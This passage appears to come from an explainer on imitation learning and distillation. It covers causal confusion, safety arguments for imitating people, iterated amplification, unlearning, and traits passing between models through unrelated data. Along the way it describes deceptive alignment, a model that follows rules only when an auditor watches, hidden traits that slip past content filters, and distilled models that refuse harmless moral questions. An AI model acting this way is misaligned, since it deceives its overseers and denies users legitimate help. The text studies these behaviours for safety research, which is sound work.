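To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any combination of input features hidden or revealed. They then let it act with different combinations to see which scored best. Thirty features allow more than a billion combinations, so the team estimated each feature's effect from a limited number of trials. In *Pong*, the method kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the symbol in the corner. In the two control tasks, it found the right features within tens of trials. But it needs either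 a score for each trial or a demonstrator who can answer questions, and the team tested it only on problems where they had added the misleading feature themselves.

Other researchers use some knowledge of how the demonstrator works. *GABRIL* (2025) records where the person is looking and trains the copy to attend to the same parts of the image. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses a common shortcut in which the copy just repeats the previous action. The method can train against this shortcut because it is identified in advance.

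Nobody has found a general fix for this problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it a "standing hazard" of imitation learning and notes that no fix for one form has been shown to work on another, apart from labour-intensive methods like DAgger. Its examples include cloned cars that stay stopped because stopped cars in the recordings usually stayed stopped, and recent robot models that respond to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. More recordings of the same kind may not help, because the misleading feature predicts the action just as well in them.

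### Imitating a trustworthy person

Some researchers have proposed behavioural cloning as a way to build safe AI. If a person would never do something terrible, a faithful imitation of that person shouldn't either. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post from 2019, Michael Cohen suggested putting a group of cooperative people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and messages, and recording what they type. A model would learn to predict their typing, and its developers would then stop training it and run many fast copies. Cohen asked whether these copies could do enough useful work to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

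Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a system trained to imitate people is unlikely to take over the world. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took over the world would therefore be imitating people very badly, and training pushes a model towards good imitation. A system that learns to maximise a reward has no such constraint, because an action no person would take may earn the highest reward.

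A theorem by Foster and colleagues gives the idea some mathematical support. It implies that with enough demonstrations, a copy's whole runs come to resemble the demonstrator's. But the theorem concerns average behaviour and assumes that the copy works in the same kind of setting as the demonstrator. Using it to rule out a departure that happens in one run in a million would require millions of demonstrated runs.

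In 2022, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved a guarantee for a more cautious imitator, which can ask for help. It keeps several models of the person it is copying that fit the data so far, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose one model expects the person to send a file with 90 per cent probability and delete it with 10 per cent, while another gives 60 and 40. The imitator sends the file with 60 per cent probability, deletes it with 10 per cent, and asks the person in the remaining 30 per cent of cases. If one of its models is correct, the imitator is unlikely to do anything the person would be very unlikely to do, and it asks for help less often over time. The full method takes too much computation to run on a large model, and any practical version is an approximation without the same guarantee.

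### Why matching behaviour leaves the process open

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, also from 2019, David Krueger raised a worry about the proposal. People plan, so a model that imitates them well will probably learn to plan too, but it is unlikely to plan in exactly the same way. For instance, a person might consider only the next few weeks, while the copy learns to plan with no time limit. The copy could then pursue a goal much further than the person would, and might seek power or resources along the way. Krueger was unsure how serious the problem was. He noted that the copy's mistakes might be harmless and that developers could choose models that are less able to plan.

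In the discussion below his post, Cohen replied that the training data would rule out the dangerous versions. If a model contained a planner that would take over the world for almost any goal, it would predict drastic actions that the recorded people never took. Krueger thought this was a very good argument, but pointed out that a neural network does not weigh every explanation as an ideal statistician would. It might learn to plan in general before it learned the human limits, which would leave a dangerous period in between.

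Cohen and Hutter examine this argument and five others. In one of the others, usually called deceptive alignment, a hidden planner forms inside the network, imitates people during training to avoid being changed, and pursues its own goal afterwards. They reply that another part of the network would have to do the imitating. The planner would not make the predictions more accurate, so training would tend to remove it gradually or reuse its weights for something more useful. It would also need beliefs about a future beyond the current calculation, which an imitator has little reason to acquire. No experiment on a large model has settled whether training would remove such a planner.

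A milder mismatch is harder to rule out. Suppose a company clones the behaviour of a bookkeeper who never moves money without approval. She may act this way because she is honest, or because she knows an auditor checks every payment. If an auditor was present throughout the recordings, both explanations predict the same actions. A copy that has learned "follow the rules when there is an auditor" will pass every test based on the recordings, then fail when it works without one. Cohen's reply doesn't help, because nothing in the data contradicts the wrong explanation.

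Causal confusion is a measured example of the same gap. De Haan and colleagues' networks matched the demonstrator's actions closely but relied on something that played no part in the demonstrator's decisions. Their failures were incompetent rather than malicious, so they don't show that copies acquire dangerous goals, but they do show that a copy's good behaviour in recorded situations is weak evidence about situations where the real cause and its stand-in no longer occur together. Recording the bookkeeper on days without an auditor would help, but only someone who has thought of that explanation will know to do it. Copying a person's brain would aim to capture the process that produces the behaviour.

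Christiano raises a different problem in *Against mimicry*. A person stacks blocks successfully 95 per cent of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks them over the other 5 per cent. A robot can also stack them, but needs ten seconds. If its only goal is to behave as the person does, it should knock the blocks over every time. The person sometimes knocks them over but never stacks them slowly, so failing gives the robot a 5 per cent chance of a match, while stacking slowly, which is what the robot's builders want, gives it none.

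Cohen accepted that an imitator could fail in this way if it had too little data or a poor approximation, but expected it to learn whatever human abilities it could. Christiano's remedy is to score the robot on how well its actions achieve the intended result and train it to raise that score. This solves the block problem but gives up the main advantage of imitation, because the highest-scoring action may be one that no person would take.

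Even a perfect copy would have the faults of the original. Commenters on *Just Imitate Humans?* pointed out that people can act badly in extreme circumstances, and thousands of fast copies working together would be in circumstances that no person has experienced. Others argued that an imitation accurate enough to be safe might take longer to build than a dangerous AI, which doesn't need a detailed model of human values. Cohen replied that an AI would need a good model of human strategic thinking to take over the world. The disagreement matters because the proposal only works if the safe copies are ready before a dangerous AI is.

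A copy also stops learning when its training ends, unlike the person it imitates. If developers add a way for it to keep learning, its later behaviour will depend on that process too, and the argument from imitation will no longer cover that behaviour.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

Imitation alone produces a copy about as capable as the person, but faster. Christiano wanted to build more capable systems while keeping the safety of imitation. His plan, iterated distillation and amplification, starts with a person and a model trained to imitate them on small tasks.

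If the person has to check a 1,000-page contract and each copy can reliably check ten pages, the person can divide the contract into 100 parts, give each part to a copy, and combine the answers. This is amplification, in which a person and many helpers do together what none of them could do alone. In the distillation step, the developers train a new model to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person has 100 copies of the new model that can each check 1,000 pages, so the group can check 100,000.

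*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) presents this as a way to train AI on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. The group can judge a hard task because its members have already solved the easier parts. The argument for safety has the same form as the argument for capability. If the person is trustworthy, and amplification and distillation both preserve trustworthiness, then the model is trustworthy after any number of rounds.

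That conclusion depends on every round succeeding. If each distillation had an independent 1 per cent chance of losing an important property, and nothing restored it, the property would have only about a 61 per cent chance of surviving 50 rounds. As with the copy that drifts off the road, failures don't build up if they are corrected, so the person would need to notice the loss in the next round and fix it. But the helpers are all copies of one model, so 100 of them may miss the same fault, and asking more of them won't reveal it. A fault that appears only in rare situations could go unnoticed for many rounds.

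There are good reasons to doubt that each distillation will be so reliable. The students that Stanton and colleagues trained often disagreed with their teachers, even when both had the same design. The new model also has to do in one go what a group did in many steps, so it may be unable to match the group, just as the robot cannot stack as quickly as the person. If its developers then train it for a high score instead of a close match, they need a separate argument that it stays safe. Amplification may fail as well, because a helper that sees only ten pages of a contract cannot notice that two clauses 600 pages apart, each harmless alone, are harmful together.

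The 2018 experiments used algorithmic tasks with known correct answers. They showed that a model could learn difficult tasks this way, but did not test whether honesty or other alignment properties lasted through many rounds. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei called their exploration of amplification and related methods preliminary. For now, developers can only assume that each round preserves alignment, and would have to check this every time.

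### How far a language model is a behavioural clone

A base model's first training closely follows the procedure of behavioural cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the text. Foster and colleagues treat this training as a case of behavioural cloning, with the same logarithmic loss.

When a language model writes, each token becomes part of its next situation, so one mistake can lead to others. Language falls into the more favourable category because tokens are discrete, and in small experiments with text, Foster and colleagues found that performance was largely independent of length. But writers remove the false starts from most text before publishing it, so, like recordings of a driver who stays in the middle of the lane, it contains few examples of recovery from mistakes. Developers who train one model on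 another can supply some of these examples through on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes and the teacher model scores the result.

A language model also lacks much of what the writers knew. Someone who complains in a restaurant review that the soup was cold has tasted it. The model is trained only on the words, so it can learn to write a confident complaint about soup that never existed. This resembles causal confusion, except that the true cause of the action is missing from the recording.

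Predicting text can also require more skill than writing it. Suppose a web page shows a very large number followed by the two prime numbers that multiply to make it. The writer could easily have started with the primes and multiplied them. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, and finding the primes from it is extremely hard. Training therefore rewards abilities that the writers may never have used, so a model that predicts people well need not think as they do or have the same limits.

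Base models also differ from Cohen's proposal in their demonstrators. His house contains a few people chosen for their good intentions, while a base model learns from millions of writers, some of them fraudsters. A faithful clone would finish a scam email if given the first half.

After a base model has learned to imitate people, developers fine-tune it and then usually train it further to earn high scores from human raters, other models or automatic tests. Those scores create new problems. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which models that learned from people's preferences misidentified the reasons for those preferences, even after many comparisons.

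Cohen and Hutter's argument applies only to systems trained purely to imitate, so at most it covers the base model. The Claude models that broke into real computer systems had been trained further, so their behaviour does not refute the argument. But the argument offers little reassurance about the models people use.

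## Distillation: training one model on another's outputs

In distillation, one model provides the examples that another learns from. Unlike a person, a model can label millions of examples and give a probability for every possible answer.

Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil described an early version of distillation in *Model Compression* (2006). The most accurate classifiers of the time were often ensembles, which combine the outputs of hundreds or thousands of models. Ensembles this large need too much memory and time to run on a device such as a hearing aid. The team used an ensemble to label many artificial examples, then trained one small neural network on those labels. The small network usually did almost as well as the ensemble.

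Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the method its present name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Their teacher network recognised handwritten digits and made 67 mistakes on 10,000 test images. A smaller network made 146 mistakes after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also learned to match the teacher's probabilities. The probabilities contain more information than a label because they can show that one handwritten 2 looks slightly like a 3 while another looks slightly like a 7.

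In another run, the team removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised about 87 per cent of the 3s in the test, and 98.6 per cent after the team raised the single number that set how readily it answered "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. Removing the examples that show a piece of knowledge therefore doesn't reliably keep a student from learning it.

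### What temperature does

The last layer of a network gives each option a raw score, called a logit. The usual formula for turning logits into probabilities has a setting called the temperature, T:

probability of option i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of option i, and the sum runs over all the options. At a temperature of 1 this gives the network's ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature makes them more even without changing their order, as three options with logits of 5, 2 and 0 show:

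| Temperature | Logit 5 | Logit 2 | Logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

During distillation, the teacher and student use the same temperature, and training lowers this loss:

loss = −T² × Σ_i q_i log p_i

The teacher's probability for option i is q_i and the student's is p_i. The factor T² offsets the effect of raising the temperature, which shrinks the corrections that training makes roughly in proportion to 1/T². Hinton and colleagues usually added a second, smaller term that rewarded the student for predicting the correct label.

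Suppose a student gives these options logits of 5, 0 and 2. It picks the same answer as the teacher with the same confidence, but ranks the two unlikely options in the wrong order. At a temperature of 1, this mistake adds about 0.08 to the loss. At a temperature of 5, it adds about 0.94, so training corrects it much more strongly. At a very high temperature, though, a small student uses much of its limited capacity to match the teacher's scores for options that hardly matter.

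### Three ways to teach a language model

A language model makes a prediction at every position in a text, so the copier has to decide where the text comes from and how much of the teacher's prediction to train the student on.

In logit distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every token. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the loss at one position as

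loss = −Σ_a q(a | c) log p(a | c)

where c is the text so far and a runs over the whole vocabulary. This is the earlier formula with a temperature of 1. It equals the teacher's entropy, which measures how spread out its probabilities are, plus the KL divergence between teacher and student. Training the student doesn't change the teacher's entropy, so lowering the loss means lowering the KL divergence.

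In sequence distillation, the student is trained only on the teacher's text, and the loss at each position is −log p of the token the teacher wrote. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give "Canberra" 90 per cent and "Sydney" 8 per cent. A student trained on these probabilities learns that "Sydney" is a more likely mistake than "Perth", but a student trained only on the text learns "Canberra" and would need many samples of the same sentence to learn the other probabilities.

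Both methods usually train the student on text it didn't write. When the student later generates its own text, a mistake can lead it into situations its training didn't cover, as happens when a driving model trained by imitation drifts towards the edge of the road. If the student makes a sign error in the third line of a calculation, the teacher's correct solution doesn't show how to continue from there. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solution and the teacher scores it, including the part after the error. This applies the idea behind DAgger to language models.

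A simple on-policy score for each token the student wrote is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student gave a token 40 per cent and the teacher gives it 80 per cent, the score is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 10 per cent, the score is −1.39 and training makes it less likely. But a negative score doesn't identify a better token. Song and Zheng explain that the correction raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to the probabilities the student already gives them, so a good alternative with a very low probability is raised very little. Comparing the two models' probabilities for all possible tokens avoids this but takes more computation.

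The copier can also choose the direction of the KL divergence. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, and reverse KL weights it by the student's. If the teacher gives a token 10 per cent and the student gives it 0.1 per cent, that token adds about 0.46 to forward KL and almost nothing to reverse KL. Swapping the two probabilities swaps these contributions. Forward KL therefore pushes a student to cover everything the teacher might write, while reverse KL pushes it to avoid what the teacher wouldn't write. The choice matters most when the student is too small to do both.

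| Method | Who writes the text | Signal at each position | What the copier needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit distillation | People or the teacher | The teacher's probabilities for all tokens | The teacher's probabilities and a shared vocabulary |
| Sequence distillation | The teacher | The token the teacher wrote | The teacher's text |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's score for the student's token, or its probabilities for all tokens | The teacher's probabilities throughout training |

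Sequence distillation is the usual choice when the teacher's probabilities are unavailable or the two models divide text into tokens differently. It also lets the developer discard bad answers before training. Logit distillation suits a developer who owns the teacher and wants more information from each token. On-policy distillation suits long tasks in which the student has to recover from its own mistakes. Developers also use on-policy distillation to combine several specialist models into one, or to let a model teach itself by having a copy that has seen the solution score the output of a copy that has not.

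The strongest available teacher doesn't always produce the best student. Song and Zheng describe experiments in which, for students of a fixed size and training budget, better teachers produced better students only up to a point, after which further improvements in the teacher made the students worse. In on-policy distillation, even a capable teacher can give misleading scores when the student's text has already gone wrong.

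### Good scores without a faithful copy

Stanton and colleagues found that student image classifiers often disagreed with teachers of the same design, and that training itself was a large part of the problem. The students had enough capacity to match their teachers but failed to do so even on the images they trained on. The match became close only when the team started a student from weights already fairly near the teacher's, which a copier who has only the teacher's outputs cannot do.

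The gap between resemblance and ability in language models became obvious in 2023, when many groups were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained such models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the best imitator's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and other skills, the models improved little or not at all on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy, which was harder for the raters to check.

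The same study found that training on a broad mix of ChatGPT's answers did not improve accuracy on a test of factual questions, but training on its answers to questions like those on the test improved it considerably. Starting from a larger base model helped more than adding broad imitation data.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out long solutions before it answers. The company also released six smaller student models, which it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. The student with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek had also trained the same base model by trial and error, without a teacher, and that version solved 47 per cent. The students had clearly learned more than style. Worked solutions include the intermediate steps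 that a short answer leaves out, and in mathematics the developer can discard solutions that reach the wrong answer.

But a small set of worked solutions isn't always enough. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested two small students of R1 on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. DeepSeek's own student with 1.5 billion weights solved 82.8 per cent, while Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of that size, solved 49.8 per cent. The other student, s1.1-1.5B, learned from only 1,000 of R1's solutions and solved 42.4 per cent, less than the chat model. DeepSeek's student also started from a base model that specialised in mathematics, so the number of examples may not explain the whole difference between the students. But s1.1-1.5B is a recent example of what Gudibande's team described, a model that writes like its teacher and solves fewer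 problems than before.

### What distilled reasoning models lose

Kini and colleagues wanted to know whether models that reason better are also as trustworthy. They compared four of DeepSeek's students, with 1.5, 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, with five chat models from the Qwen and Llama families. The figures are averages, in per cent except for toxicity, which is a score out of 100:

| Measure | Five chat models | Four distilled models | Range among the distilled models |
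|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmless moral questions | 0.52 | 32.00 | 15.7 to 49.8 |
| Refusal of questions about events after the training data ends | 24.52 | 8.15 | 0.43 to 13.48 |
| Private details leaked, no examples given | 86.30 | 81.47 | 70.72 to 88.72 |
| Private details leaked after three examples of refusing | 22.36 | 5.12 | 1.67 to 12.06 |
| Private details leaked after three examples of disclosing | 96.53 | 49.70 | 39.56 to 70.61 |
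| Toxicity of continuations, neutral instructions | 17.72 | 20.28 | 15.72 to 23.29 |

Each moral question described a short everyday situation, such as telling a frightened little brother that the dentist is going to hurt, and the model had to judge it "wrong" or "not wrong". The distilled models declined to answer about a third of these questions. On a separate set of harmful requests, the chat models handled 80 per cent safely, compared with 20 per cent for the distilled models. The distilled models refused too many moral questions and too few harmful requests, so making them more or less likely to refuse overall would not correct both problems.

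When asked about events after its training data ends, a model should usually say that it doesn't know. The 14-billion-parameter student declined only 0.43 per cent of these questions. About 23 per cent of its replies contained the expected answer, and most of the rest were wrong. The chat model of the same size answered slightly fewer questions correctly but declined 24 per cent, so it gave far fewer wrong answers.

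In the privacy test, the team gave each model a list of people with details such as email addresses, then asked for one person's details. Leaks fell on average in all three versions of the test, although the 7-billion student leaked more than the chat model of its size in two of them. In the version that included examples of disclosing details, the distilled models explicitly refused only about 15 per cent of requests and leaked in about 50 per cent. They did neither in the remaining 35 per cent or so. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models failing to find the detail or finish their reasoning, rather than from refusing to disclose it.

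Averages over four models also hide large differences. The average rate of stereotyped replies to neutral prompts rose from 4.91 to 10.50 per cent, almost entirely because the smallest student agreed with a stereotype 39 per cent of the time. The other three did so at most 2 per cent of the time. On toxicity, two students scored higher than the chat models of their size and two scored lower. All four students scored between about 16 and 23, while those chat models ranged from 8 to 33. The narrower range would be expected if the shared training text had set the level, but the team can't confirm this because it didn't test R1 itself.

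The study compared DeepSeek's four students with chat models, but DeepSeek made the students from two mathematics models and two general base models that had not had the same training in how to refuse. The comparison therefore measures what changes when a user replaces a chat model with a distilled one of the same size. Showing that distillation removed a behaviour the student once had would also require testing the four models the students were made from.

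The s1.1 models allow a cleaner comparison because they did start from Qwen chat models. Kini and colleagues list them under supervised fine-tuning, but they were trained on R1's written solutions, which makes them students of R1 by sequence distillation. Their average toxicity was 41.93. They leaked private details in 82.72 per cent of cases after being shown examples of refusing, and they refused 82.73 per cent of the harmless moral questions. Fine-tuning on a thousand worked solutions, chosen to teach reasoning, had undone much of the chat models' earlier training. The study's summary chart combines results from different kinds of model, and its steep falls in moral judgement (from 59.1 to 25.7 per cent) and privacy come from the s1.1 models, not DeepSeek's students.

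The refusal figures also need some caution. The smallest s1.1 model refused every harmless moral question when given no examples, and none when given five. Such a complete change would be unlikely if the model were refusing because of the questions' content. The score may be counting rambling replies that never reach a verdict as refusals, which would be a failure of format more than of values. Anyone who finds a high refusal rate in a copied model should read some of the replies before trying to fix it.

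### When loss is useful

Distillation's failure to copy all of a teacher's abilities is an advantage when the missing ability is dangerous. Developers sometimes try to remove a particular ability from a model, such as detailed knowledge of biological weapons, using methods called unlearning. Most of these methods only suppress the ability, and anyone with the weights can restore it with a short round of fine-tuning, known as a relearning attack.

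Lee, Foote and colleagues showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) that this can happen even when suppression looks perfect. They trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean standing in for the dangerous ability. They trained a second model, the oracle, only on the English. Then they trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students matched the oracle almost exactly.

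The team then attacked all three models by training them on Korean for up to 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, and kept the most damaging of ten learning rates. The student that had started from the bilingual weights relearned Korean quickly, while the one that had started from random weights took about as long as the oracle, which had never learned it. The same pattern appeared when the team tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The two students gave nearly identical outputs before the attack, so comparing their outputs would not have revealed which one still had the ability in its weights.

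An oracle isn't available in practice, since making one means retraining without the unwanted data. So Lee and colleagues used a suppressed model as the teacher instead. One of their unlearning methods trained the bilingual model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens whenever it read Korean. The model's loss on Korean rose from 3.47 to 12.38, while its loss on English hardly changed. Pure guessing among its roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.45. A student with random starting weights then learned from this teacher on both languages. The student resisted relearning much better than its teacher, and in some cases almost as well as a model that had never seen the unwanted data.

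*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, by a member of the team, explains the result this way. Training builds up weights that support many abilities at once, rather than storing each ability separately. Unlearning changes the outputs but leaves most of that structure in place, so an attacker only has to reconnect it. A new student builds its structure from the teacher's outputs alone. The teacher's outputs on Korean text contain almost no information, so the student has almost nothing to learn Korean from, even though it processes Korean text during training.

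A critic commenting on *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the team's forum post about the paper, suspected that a simpler method would work as well. The critic argued that a suppressed model that outputs noise on harmful text and behaves normally otherwise is just a harmful-text detector, so the developer could train a detector with little compute and leave the harmful text out of the distillation. The team replied that a teacher can leak knowledge through its outputs on harmless text. Suppose the developer removes every sentence that places a company's data centre in one city, but keeps a sentence that places another of its data centres in a second city. When predicting the second city's name, the teacher will still give some probability to the first city, and the student will learn it. Hinton's student learned about 3s in much the same way. In the team's early experiments, filtering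 failed on simple stories but worked on Korean, where the unwanted text looks very different from the rest. Nobody had tested whether a suppressed teacher leaks in the same way.

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the suppressed model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

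The student starts as an intact copy of the suppressed model when α is 0, and from random weights when α and β are both 1. More damage gives more protection but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of full retraining on filtered data with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation, and the developer had to label only 0.01 per cent of the training data. According to the forum discussion, about 30 per cent of the computation gave half of the protection. The critic called this "brutally expensive", while the researchers pointed out that many companies distil their models anyway and could add an unlearning step first at little extra expense.

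Results on a more realistic model were weaker. The team applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion weights, to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. The model became harder to attack, but its score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell by 4.88 per cent on average, and the overall trade-off was no better than that of rival methods. When the team raised α to 0.6, the score after repair fell from 55 to 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing on a four-option test. Lee and colleagues blame a shortage of computation, which limited the repair to 0.015 per cent as much text as Google had used to train the model.

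Even in the small experiments, the model that had never learned multiplication and division reached about 50 per cent accuracy on them under the strongest attack, because the attack in effect taught it how to do them. Distillation removes the attacker's head start, but it can't stop anyone from teaching the model again.

The protection also depends on the student's initial weights. DeepSeek's students began as base models already trained on a large part of the internet, so they had any dangerous knowledge those models had, regardless of what the teacher's outputs contained. A developer who wants this protection needs a student with random or heavily damaged weights, which rules out the cheapest and most common form of distillation.

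*Bitter Lessons* speculates that the same mechanism could help with a deceptive teacher, one that behaves well while hiding harmful tendencies. A new student would learn "what the teacher is pretending to be" without learning the hidden tendencies. In the forum discussion, the team was more confident about visible behaviour, such as refusals, than about hidden goals. The idea also assumes that the teacher's outputs contain no trace of what it is hiding, but text that looks harmless to a person may contain one.

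## How a trait can pass through unrelated data

A student can acquire a teacher's trait from training data unrelated to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They found that a teacher with a preference for owls could pass it on by writing only lists of numbers. *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

Developers use filters to remove wrong answers or harmful advice from a teacher's text. These filters depend on what the text means, so they can miss a trait that passes through a list of numbers with no particular meaning.

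### Owls and numbers

The main experiment had five steps:

1. Take a language model and give it a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) telling it that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue many short lists of numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the owl prompt. This is the student.
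5. Ask the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. A typical request listed five numbers and asked for up to ten more, each with at most three digits. Their owl teacher's answer began 654, 823, 571, 298.

Nature Asia's press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports that the students mentioned their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time. Students of a teacher with no favourite mentioned the same animal or tree 12 per cent of the time, so training on numbers does not produce the preference by itself. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

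Cloud and colleagues then tested a more serious trait, emergent misalignment, which is the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. Their teacher had been trained on insecure program code. This teacher also wrote lists of numbers, and the team removed any numbers with negative associations, such as 666. The student still produced harmful answers. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the team kept only correct solutions whose reasoning looked harmless. A student trained on these solutions gave misaligned answers to open questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

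The filters might have missed some hidden reference to the trait. To check, the team asked language models to classify the data, gave a model examples in its prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait, and read many examples themselves. None of this reliably revealed the trait. Changing the student gave better evidence. A coded message about owls should have worked regardless of which model the student was based on. However, numbers from a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

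The one exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version. The *Nature* paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore states the condition as the same or "behaviourally matched" base models. Later experiments have weakened this condition further.

### Reading digits after training on noise

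Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this experiment with 100 different random starts. Their network has 13 outputs, one for each digit and three extras with no meaning. The teacher and student begin with identical random weights.

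The teacher trains on 50,000 images of digits, using only its ten digit outputs. The student trains only on 60,000 images of random noise, learning to match the teacher's three other outputs, which have no meaning. When its digit outputs are then tested on real images of digits, the student classifies 55 per cent correctly on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, although single runs range from 26 to 76 per cent.

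This is a stricter test than Hinton's experiment with the missing 3s, in which the student still saw other digits and the teacher's probabilities for "3". The transfer works because, as *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains, the digit outputs and the extra outputs have separate final weights but share every layer before them. When the teacher learns to read digits, the shared layers change, and so do the extra outputs. The student adjusts its own shared layers to reproduce that change. Its final weights for the digit outputs keep their initial random values, which are useful only because the teacher started with the same values.

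### Why a small imitation step leads towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the simplest case. Let θ₀ stand for the starting weights and f(θ, x) for the network's outputs on input x. The student is at θ₀, and the teacher has moved a small step d to θ₀ + d. The Jacobian J(x) is a table of how fast each output changes as each weight changes, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J(x)d. Suppose the student trains to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. One step of gradient descent, with a small step size η, then gives:

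gradient at θ₀ = J(x)ᵀ [f(θ₀, x) − f(θ₀ + d, x)] ≈ −J(x)ᵀJ(x)d

student's average step s ≈ η × average over x of J(x)ᵀJ(x)d

d · s ≈ η × average over x of |J(x)d|²

The last line is the inner product of the two steps, which is positive if the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction. It is an average of squared lengths, so it cannot be negative, whatever inputs the copier chooses. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no first-order effect on the outputs that the student imitates. Training on the teacher's next-token probabilities adds a weighting matrix between Jᵀ and J, but this cannot make the result negative either.

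Suppose the teacher acquired a trait through a training step d that reduced some loss, such as the error on handwritten digits. Then d points opposite to the gradient of that loss, so a student step with a positive inner product with d also reduces the loss, even though the student has none of the data used to compute it.

One example is a network with two weights and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by d = (1, 0.5). The student trains only on the input (1, 1), for which J = (1, 1).

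- The teacher's output on this input has risen by Jd = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.
- The student's step points along JᵀJd = (1.5, 1.5). With η = 0.1, it moves by (0.15, 0.15).
- The inner product of (1.5, 1.5) with d is 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25, which is 1.5 squared.

Suppose the trait is a higher output on the input (1, 0). The student never trains on that input, but its output there rises by 0.15. If it keeps training until it matches the teacher on (1, 1), it will have moved by (0.75, 0.75) and will have three quarters of the teacher's trait.

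The student will also differ from the teacher on other inputs. On the input (1, −1.5), the teacher's output rose by 0.25, while the student's falls by 0.375. A student can therefore move towards its teacher overall and still move away from it on a particular behaviour. If the student had trained only on (1, −2), where the teacher's output did not change, it would not have moved.

### What the theorem leaves out

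The theorem covers one small step, but students train for many. Kitkana and Arora measured whether the student's steps kept pointing towards better digit recognition. About 78 per cent of them did, but only slightly. The average cosine similarity was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When they removed this small component from every step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, the level of guessing, although the student matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before. In this network, a weak but persistent alignment explains nearly all of the transfer. The theorem doesn't guarantee this result, which comes from an experiment on a small network.

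The teacher may also have moved too far for the approximation to hold. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) derived the same one-step formula and varied how far the teacher moved. As the teacher moved farther, the student's accuracy first rose, because the signal was stronger, and then fell.

They also tested a case where the imitated outputs reveal little of the trait. They trained networks to classify both digits and clothes, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started as a copy of the network from before that change and was trained only to match the teacher's digit outputs on images of digits. A narrow network confused the clothes at 41 per cent of the teacher's rate, and two small image-recognition networks picked up almost none of the confusion. A simulated quantum network, the paper's main subject, reached 95 per cent. What a student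 inherits therefore depends partly on how closely its design links one task to another.

The guarantee doesn't hold if the student and teacher start with different weights. In the two-weight example, suppose the teacher started at (0, 0) and the student starts at (2, 0). On the input (1, 1), the student outputs 2 and the teacher outputs 1.5. The student lowers both its weights to match the teacher's output, although the teacher had raised both of its own.

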